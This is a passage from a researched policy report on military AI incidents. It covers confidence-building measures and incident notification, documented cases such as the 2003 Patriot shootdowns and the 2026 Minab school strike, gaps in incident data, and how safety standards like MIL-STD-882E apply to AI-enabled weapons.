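# Military AI Incidents: International Standards, Data Sharing and Confidence-Building

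## What are military AI incidents and confidence-building measures?

A military AI incident is an event in which the development, failure or use of an AI-enabled military system causes, or nearly causes, unintended harm or a dangerous misreading by another state. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended conflict, such as notifying each other of exercises, exchanging information or agreeing rules of behaviour. CBMs are relevant to military AI incidents because a country can mistake a malfunction in its neighbour's armed forces for an attack.

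*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many of the diplomatic talks held in this area in 2025 were still exploratory. Governments were defining terms and identifying concerns more than developing solutions.

### What AI does in armed forces

Most military AI is used for tasks such as perception, navigation, cyber defence and logistics, rather than as a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN. Software searches satellite images and drone footage for threats that a human analyst might miss, and lets an uncrewed aircraft keep operating after losing its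 radio link. It also monitors networks for intruders and predicts which aircraft parts will need replacing.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes options, such as targets, to human commanders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an American tool that relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. One example would be an air-defence battery that fires by itself at whatever it classes as an incoming missile.

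Command combines these functions. The Maven Smart System gives American commanders an AI-enabled picture of the battlefield and tools for managing it. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Consolidation on that scale presumably adds risk, because a fault that would once have affected one headquarters could now affect many.

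### Accidents, near misses, misuse and attacks

An accident is an event whose outcome nobody wanted. For example, a target-recognition program that performs well in the desert may fail in snow. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that good performance in one environment does not carry over to another. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an air-defence system classifies an airliner as a missile and an officer cancels the launch.

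A near miss happens at a particular time and place, so somebody can report it, whereas a hazard can be a standing danger. *AI-Enabled Military Systems Escalate Global Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies missile-armed uncrewed vessels as an "AI hazard" because harm was plausible but had not yet occurred.

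In cases of misuse, the software works as designed, but people apply it to a task for which it is unfit, break the rules for its use or trust it too far. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and writers on military AI have often treated it as a likely cause of accidents. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to the bias. This experimental result may not hold in battle. The study also does not rule out errors by headquarters, which may write standing procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

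"Deliberate attack" can mean that a government orders its AI-enabled system to strike, or that an outsider tampers with the system, by corrupting its training data or breaking into its software, so that it strays or fires without orders from its owner. Tampering still produces a military AI incident, because the owner did not intend the harm. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's UNIDIR survey of risks, makes a similar distinction between unintended safety failures and malicious attacks on AI systems, and separates both from the errors people make when they work with machines.

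Outsiders cannot easily make that distinction. A drone crossing the border produces the same radar track whether its navigation software failed, its crew entered the wrong route, a third party hijacked it or a general sent it. Software adds to the difficulty. Many AI models are opaque even to the people who run them, so the owner may take a long time to diagnose an error, or may never manage to. Tampering is also hard to rule out. A RAND Europe study in UNIDIR's *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026) concluded that every military AI capability is also a new surface for an adversary to attack. And there may be no fault to find. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something that no commander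 in the same situation would have wanted.

The claim in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) that "confident attribution becomes impossible" seems too strong, at least for accidents. A government normally knows whether it gave an order, but it lacks a way to make a suspicious rival believe its denial. CNAS concedes that this difficulty is not entirely new, since states have never been sure that an enemy soldier who opens fire is carrying out his government's wishes. Autonomous systems add doubt about whether any human intended the act.

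### Three routes from a failure to a crisis

**Direct harm** is the simplest route. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a combat drone whose image classifier mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and passes the error to a remote command post. The identity of the victims can matter as much as their number. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) highlights the danger that in a proxy war, where great powers back local forces, an autonomous system might misidentify its target and hit a great power's own assets.

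AI systems that are not weapons can also cause incidents. Another hypothetical case in Puscas's survey of risks involves a malfunction in a program that uses sensor data to plan the maintenance of fighter jets. The malfunction might only keep the jets on the ground, but it could also lead to one failing during a bombing exercise and killing people.

An incident can be **misread** even if no one is hurt. A drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace when tensions are high may do no damage and still persuade the neighbour that an operation has begun. If an autonomous system opens fire, the other government has to guess whether political leaders intended it as a signal or it was a mistake. The error can also start on the observer's side. AI that analyses data for early warning may report an escalation because it misclassifies what people are doing, and there are few examples of rare events,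 such as a nuclear attack, to train it on.

Scholars distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation, and the difference matters for any warning system. Puscas describes escalation as accidental when it results from a misstep or incorrect use of a weapon, and as inadvertent when a state deliberately does something it believes is harmless but crosses a threshold that matters to its adversary. A state can report a misstep, but in the inadvertent case it does not know there is anything to report until the other side reacts.

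The last route is **speed**, when escalation moves faster than people can interrupt it. Chinese scholars have called combat at a pace beyond human control a battlefield "singularity", and Americans have called it "hyperwar". CNAS describes how states could reach that point unwillingly, as each side fears that the other's machines will decide faster and so removes people from decisions it would rather have left to them. A minor error, such as fire on friendly troops, could then grow into something far worse before anyone steps in. Financial markets are a partial analogy, because even fairly simple algorithms have interacted there in complex and unexpected ways.

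Leaders may also be unable to stop what they started. A drone that works without a radio link cannot receive an order to return, so fighting might continue after a ceasefire. This has happened with human forces. In the War of 1812, the armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news had not yet reached them.

Of the three routes, the one through speed rests most on conjecture. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out. Fast systems remove the time they need to do so. Escalation also doesn't require a machine to decide on war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how it could instead result from people and automated systems reacting to one another in a hurry, without knowing all the facts.

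In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, several states name technical failure and the speed and scale of AI-supported operations as possible causes of unintended escalation. Several also expect AI to help keep the peace, for example by giving leaders a clearer picture of events.

### Confidence-building measures

The United Nations defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. The modern practice grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Less than a year later, in June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, who used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The two countries also signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

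The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted voluntary measures to notify one another of major military activities, observe them and exchange information about them. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. Diplomats later applied the idea to outer space and cyber security. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states draw on the 2011 version of the Vienna Document for measures on military AI.

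What counts as a CBM varies so much between fields that a classification helps. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas), the final report of UNIDIR's project on the subject, divides CBMs into actions to take (transparency and cooperation measures) and actions to avoid (constraint measures).

| Kind of CBM | Type of measure | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information exchange on policies | European states share lists of their national cyber-security terms |
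| Transparency | Information exchange on activities and events | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report outbreaks of infectious disease |
| Transparency | Risk-reduction notifications | States warn of a spacecraft's uncontrolled, high-risk re-entry |
| Transparency | Contacts and visits | Foreign experts visit space launch sites |
| Cooperation | Points of contact | Governments name officials to handle messages about cyber incidents |
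| Cooperation | Dialogue and consultations | States consult to reduce misperceptions over cyber activity |
| Cooperation | Capacity-building | Developing countries receive training in space technology |
| Constraint | Limits on behaviour or capabilities | The 1999 Vienna Document limits how often states may hold very large exercises |

States have accepted constraint measures less often than the others in multilateral talks. Constraints come closest to arms control, in which states agree to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. Arms control treaties are typically legally binding, and many provide for verification so that parties can check each other's compliance. Most CBMs are not legally binding and do not provide for verification, though the Vienna Document does include inspections. They address what states know about each other and how they behave, without limiting their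 arsenals. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, some states have insisted that CBMs must not become a substitute for a binding treaty, while others regard them as a worthwhile goal in themselves.

CBMs are voluntary, which is a weakness. Puscas's 2022 paper lists the usual problems: states apply measures selectively, deceive one another, or change course when domestic politics changes. Yet the absence of a legal obligation has sometimes made states readier to take part. The border measures between India and China are a fair guide to what to expect from CBMs. They did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but CNAS judges that the norms behind them probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided firearms.

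### Notification and lesson-sharing

"Incident reporting" can mean two activities. Notification is a message to another state about an incident, meant to prevent misreading and escalation, and it has to work within minutes or hours. Lesson-sharing is an exchange of findings over months, meant to prevent the same failure elsewhere. Puscas's typology lists risk-reduction notifications separately from the exchange of information about events, but the two are easily confused in discussion. When UNIDIR gathered delegates from all the UN's regional groups in May 2024, they raised incident reporting and "some form of mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour" together.

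If a military drone with faulty navigation software crosses a border at three in the morning, the first message to the other state should identify the aircraft, give its position, state whether it is armed, make clear that nobody ordered the crossing and explain what its owner is doing to bring it back. The message need not explain the cause, which the owner probably does not know yet. It must reach somebody who is awake and able to hold back a response, so it should go through a hotline or to a point of contact, which is an office or official that a state designates to receive and answer such messages. According to CNAS, a private military channel also lets the other side ask questions, and both sides may feel less pressure to save face than they would in public.

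Months later, investigators may find that the drone's software loses track of its position under particular conditions. Anyone who flies a similar aircraft would want to know. To learn from the finding, their engineers would need logs, the software version, the conditions in which it failed and the fix that worked. They can exchange these through expert meetings or a shared database, neither of which needs staff on duty around the clock. But an enemy could use the same details to make the drone fail again.

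The two activities also require different kinds of trust. Notification depends mainly on the receiver, who must believe within minutes a statement it cannot check, while lesson-sharing depends on the sender trusting that nobody will exploit the weakness it has revealed. Rivals can reasonably attempt notification long before they share lessons, because even enemies have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, lists incident notification protocols among the measures that states, particularly the United States and China, urgently need. Lesson-sharing is more likely between allies, because they often operate the same equipment and have less to fear from one another.

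Neither activity covers everything. If two automated systems escalate within seconds, no message will arrive in time, and only limits that states have already set on where such systems go and what they may do can help. Notification also fails if a government calls an event an accident too soon and its own investigation later finds otherwise, because recipients will doubt its next message more. A first message is safer if it separates what the sender knows from what it is still trying to find out. If every notification obliged the sender to hand over its technical findings afterwards, officers would hesitate to send one just when delay does the most harm.

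## What is on record about incidents involving military AI?

The best-documented cases are more than twenty years old and involve rule-based software, not the machine learning that people usually mean by AI today. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, and investigators published a fair amount about the causes. Cases recorded since 2023 involve far more deaths and several detailed accusations, but no military has published a finding that AI caused the harm in any of the recent cases below.

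### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's computer classifies an object by how it flies and by whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has studied Patriot for the US Army for decades, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

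In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

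*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a partial picture of the airspace. The US Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

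The board also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's engagement mode is less clear. The British summary says the crew launched the missile but does not mention the mode, while Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were already running in automatic mode.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible but lead to different fixes. Someone who knew only the American account would fix the transponder and might leave the classification criteria unchanged.

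The second shootdown came in early April, and a precaution taken after the first helped cause it. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order triggered a launch. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor shot down the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

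Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on White's death because its commander had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman quoted in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) did not know what the review had concluded. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

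A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance throughout the Iraq war. It published a short summary and kept the full report classified. The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success, but found the operating protocol "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties around them.

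The encrypted IFF mode had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley had heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and described the dangers of the automatic mode in a paper the following year. The Army did not act on the paper. A system for sharing near misses would not have been enough here, because the organisation that needed the information already had it.

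The evidence on the Tornado is stronger than the evidence on the other case. The British board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, and it credited the US Army's openness for much of what it learned. The Defense Science Board warned that data on the friendly-fire incidents was often too limited to establish exact causes. It also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. This is the only event in this section in which one force misidentified another's air defences as hostile, and both forces were American.

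### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest public account is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). By the time it was published, a London monitoring group had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at no more than 168. Other counts are higher; Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175.

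There is good evidence that US forces carried out the Iran school strike, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military inquiry found US forces were likely responsible. Turse reported that the military had attributed the strike to a "targeting error". President Trump told reporters in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us."

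The cause of the error is known only in outline. The school building had been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until it was fenced off more than a decade ago. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information never reached the people who develop targets. Gizmodo, relaying *The New York Times*, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command.

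In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's conclusion about the point of impact is consistent with the account of stale records, because a missile can hit the building on a target list even when the list is wrong.

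Suspicion fell on AI almost at once because American forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that critics argued overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and needless civilian deaths. But former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base would have come from a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Officials quoted by *The New York Times* also thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

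Most of these people are anonymous, and some may have reasons to protect the software. But their account fits what the Associated Press found later, and the AP's long reconstruction never mentions AI. Based on the public evidence, people probably failed to update or pass on a record, and nobody has shown that AI was a cause.

That does not rule out a role for AI. Software can leave an old error in place, or speed up the work so much that reviewers miss it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. An investigation could determine whether that happened to the people who reviewed the Minab target.

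The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, so that it flags inconsistent intelligence and helps analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself, and it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The changes suggest that Maven had no reliable way to catch the outdated record before February, but they do not show that it made matters worse.

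The investigation remains unpublished. Lawmakers say Central Command has had an initial version since April, according to Egypt Independent. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

### Disputed cases from other wars

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers alleged that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, but it does not dispute that software helps its analysts find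 targets. The officers' testimony is detailed but anonymous, and it does not link the program's errors to particular deaths in a way that outsiders could check. If the officers are right, the problem was more misuse than malfunction, because commanders accepted an error rate they knew about.

The United States has been more open about an earlier case. After its strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, the group that counted the dead in Minab, calls this the first time the US military has publicly acknowledged using AI in individual strikes. Reports put the civilian dead at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. It is unusual for both the use of AI and the harm to be on the official record, but the record doesn't show whether they were linked.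 The software may have identified the right building, and the casualty may have been a passer-by.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to look beyond single strikes by examining the early use of Maven in Somalia. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians, and its headline makes the stronger claim that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". The finding counts against promises that such tools make strikes more precise. It is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because more strikes or looser rules could also explain a rise that coincides with new software.

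Ukraine has a great deal of experience with automated drones, but it has produced little that an outsider could use as a case file. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The remark carries some weight because it comes from a practitioner, but it gives no date, place or system that anyone could investigate.

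### What public incident databases hold

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, include military systems, but both depend on what journalists have already found out. The database groups press reports under numbered incidents, and the monitor draws its entries from news coverage.

The Patriot shootdowns appear in the AI Incident Database as incidents 444 and 445, with three and four reports respectively. One of the reports is The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), on the weapon's chequered history. The titles of the two entries show the risk of working from such material. The first attributes the battery that hit the Tornado to the US Air Force, though it belonged to the Army. According to the second, Patriot "misclassified" the Navy aircraft and killed its pilot "upon approval to fire". In Hawley's account, the system was tracking a missile that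 did not exist, and nobody meant to approve anything. An engineer who relied on the second title would miss the most useful lesson of the case, that an order to prepare could fire the weapon.

Counting the entries in these collections would not help much either, because the total would combine Patriot's rule-based software of 2003 with armed uncrewed vessels that the OECD lists only as a hazard. The total would also rise when newspapers became more interested in AI, even if incidents had not become more frequent.

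Press coverage is also selective. Minab became known because many children died and because satellite images and video survived, even though Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out. A drone that goes off course over an empty sea, or a near miss that an operator stops in time, leaves no such evidence. Failures in logistics or cyber defence are even easier to keep secret. Armed forces that investigate themselves and face a free press will therefore look more accident-prone than those that do neither.

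### Why nobody can calculate a rate

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of uses. Patriot is a rare case with figures for both, but its rate depends on what counts as a use. Hawley divides the two shootdowns by 11 engagements, which gives 18%. Dividing them by the 41,000 coalition sorties gives about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate lower still. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 18% is how often Patriot's targets were friendly when it fired, while the one in 20,000 is the risk to a coalition pilot on each sortie.

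There is no count of incidents involving recent systems because there is no shared definition of an incident. A definition that requires AI to have caused the harm would exclude the Minab strike on present evidence, while one that requires only that AI was in use would include almost every mistaken strike of the Iran war. An agreed format for recording incidents would make counts more consistent, but states have not adopted one.

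The number of uses is nearly as hard to establish. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the war's first 38 days, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. These figures can't serve as the denominator for an incident rate because Maven also sifts images and suggests targets that nobody attacks, and there is no public count of those uses. Since the software supported nearly every strike, there are also hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

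Accuracy figures cannot fill the gap in incident records because they do not measure how often people were harmed. Livingstone cites 2024 figures of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts, which describe how well each recognised objects. People are also supposed to check the software's output before a strike, and the software has changed since those figures were produced.

There is also no general duty to publish. The commentary on Maven points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. The armed forces usually hold the logs needed to determine whether AI was at fault, and they decide whether anyone else sees them. Neither the small number of confirmed cases nor the large number of accusations is therefore good evidence of how common incidents are. The record establishes only that highly automated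 weapons have killed friendly forces at least twice and that AI has supported strikes that harmed civilians.

Even a reliable finding that failures are rare would offer limited reassurance. The Defense Science Board observed of Patriot that a very unlikely failure can still kill people when there are millions of opportunities for it. To illustrate with a hypothetical error rate, if one target in a thousand were wrong, there would have been 13 such mistakes in the first 38 days in Iran.

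## Which military and civilian standards can states draw on?

A standard is an agreed document that sets out how people should design, test, manage or report something. No single standard covers a military AI system from its first requirements to its disposal, so a state that wants to prevent incidents, or to describe them in terms other states recognise, has to combine several. Most of the standards it needs already exist, but they were mostly written for conventional hardware and software, and they fit less well when a program's error rate depends on conditions such as the weather.

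### How a standard is made and what gives it force

Committees write most civilian standards. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies send experts to a committee, which drafts a text and puts it to a vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO's committee on AI, which it runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has American and Chinese members, so engineers from the two countries already negotiate definitions there.

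A military standard usually has a single owner. The US Department of Defense owns *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard practice for system safety, which dates from 2012. Officials have been working on its future since 2021. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation from the Pentagon's engineering office, describe a working group drawn from the armed services, the Missile Defense Agency and specialist offices, including the one for AI. The group's technical team found 62 gaps in the standard, and the group can recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one instead. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, subgroups submit gaps, the chairs remove duplicates, and the working group responds before anyone revises the text. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) remains the current version.

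A company must follow MIL-STD-882E when a contract cites it; publication alone does not make this or any other standard binding. If the contract cites the standard but none of its optional tasks, the company must meet only the general requirements. A buyer who wants a particular hazard analysis must request that task by number.

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, is an order within the Pentagon, so it applies without a contract. A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies also follow civilian standards by choice, and some pay an outside auditor to certify that they do, often because customers want a certificate.

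### A target-recognition system from requirements to retirement

Suppose an American drone carries a small warhead and software that recognises armoured vehicles in camera images. In one mode the drone marks possible targets for an operator, and in the other it attacks on its own while the operator watches and can stop it.

Before anyone writes code, the buyer and supplier have to agree on what the drone must do. In February, ISO (2026) published a standard for this, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7, which gives detailed requirements for applying a general engineering life cycle to defence systems. Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme manager and contractor also start a hazard log that both the contractor and the government can consult.

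The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the drone's autonomous mode. It requires three senior officials to approve the drone before formal development. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

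The team then collects and labels images, the step where the military documents help least. The directive calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E does not cover training data. The civilian standard ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful because its controls cover the origin, quality and preparation of data. A team that kept such records could check whether its images included any snow.

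The directive requires testing under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software. The DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university, records newer and more detailed advice in a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, which came two months after a new instruction on operational testing.

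Before the drone is approved for use, a designated authority must accept the remaining safety risk, lawyers must complete their review, and senior officials must approve the drone a second time. Once it is in service, its operators need training, and the programme office must watch for changes in the environment, the incoming data or the way units use it. The office must also update the hazard log and help investigate serious mishaps.

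Changes after approval are harder to govern. The drone needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. That test suits a weapon that gets a major upgrade every few years, but if engineers retrain the model every month, each update may look minor even though the drone behaves quite differently by the end of the year.

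MIL-STD-882E covers disposal when a system is retired, but it was written mainly for physical hazards. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations plan how to take AI systems out of service safely. For the drone, that would include finding every aircraft that still carries a withdrawn version of the model.

### Working one hazard through the matrix

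The core of MIL-STD-882E is a table that combines how bad a mishap could be with how likely it is. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury, damage or environmental harm. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough to make it "catastrophic". The percentages below are an example from the standard's appendix, which *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) reproduces.

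| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

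One hazard is that the drone mistakes a civilian bus for an armoured vehicle and attacks it. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. In a hypothetical case, the software makes this mistake once in 10,000 encounters with a bus in desert trials, the operator catches nine errors in ten, and a drone meets 50 buses in its service life. The chance that it wrongly attacks at least one is then about 0.05%. That probability is classed as "remote", which, combined with catastrophic severity, makes the risk Serious.

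In snow, the same software on the same drone might be wrong once in 100 encounters. That raises the chance over the drone's life to about 5%, which is "probable", and makes the risk High. The operator matters just as much. If crews come to trust the software and stop catching its errors, the chance rises to about 0.5% even in the desert, and that risk is High too.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that errors are independent. Every drone in the fleet runs the same model, so if one misidentifies a bus in a certain light, the next probably will too.

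The standard addresses part of this problem. It states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data", and it adds a second table for software that replaces probability with the software's degree of control. If the drone can attack with no possibility of timely intervention, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. The same work is required if an independent safeguard has time to intervene, because the possible result is still a death. If the programme skips this work, it must record the risk as High, and someone must either formally accept the risk or pay for the missing analysis.

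Software that only informs an operator's decision can qualify for lighter treatment that involves no analysis of its code. That is reasonable if the operator has time and other sources of information. It is much less reasonable if people approve suggestions within seconds, as Israeli officers alleged happened with Lavender, because the software then comes close to making the decision.

Machine learning also makes the second table less useful. Engineers can read the code of an ordinary program and find the faulty rule. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, so engineers can learn little from the surrounding code about how it handles buses.

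*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes estimating the missing probability by taking the error rate measured in tests, adding a statistical margin for cases the tests did not include, and allowing separately for failure of the computer itself. The result can then go into an ordinary hazard analysis. But such margins generally assume that new cases resemble the test cases, and an enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. In civil aviation, where regulators set numerical limits for catastrophic failures, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) found a more basic obstacle: safety engineers and machine-learning specialists often define the same terms differently.

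*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) assessed the safety of an underwater robot. The study identified hazards, traced the chain of events leading to each, and combined the chains into "fault trees" from which engineers can calculate a probability. Setting a safety target was difficult. One option was to require the robot to be as safe as human divers, but there was little data on how safe divers were. An army that wanted its software to be as safe as a human gunner would need the same kind of data on gunners.

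Defence engineers are still adapting their safety methods to AI. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), which draws on work on US Army aviation, described policies affecting so many disciplines as "lacking detailed guidance". Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats safety cases as a necessary addition to hazard analysis. They suit machine learning better than a risk matrix alone because the argument has to name the environment, so engineers can tell when it no longer applies.

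The matrix measures severity by deaths, injuries, damage and money, but not by how another state might react, which is a more serious omission for international purposes. Suppose the drone strays across a tense border and lands undamaged in a field. If nobody is hurt and the drone cost less than $100,000, the severity is "negligible" and the risk cannot rise above Medium, even if the neighbouring government takes the flight for the start of an attack. The Pentagon could fix this without waiting for a new edition, because the standard allows tailored definitions if the relevant service formally approves them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* cites work that did something similar by writing new severity categories for the harms of language models.

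### Legal and policy review of weapons

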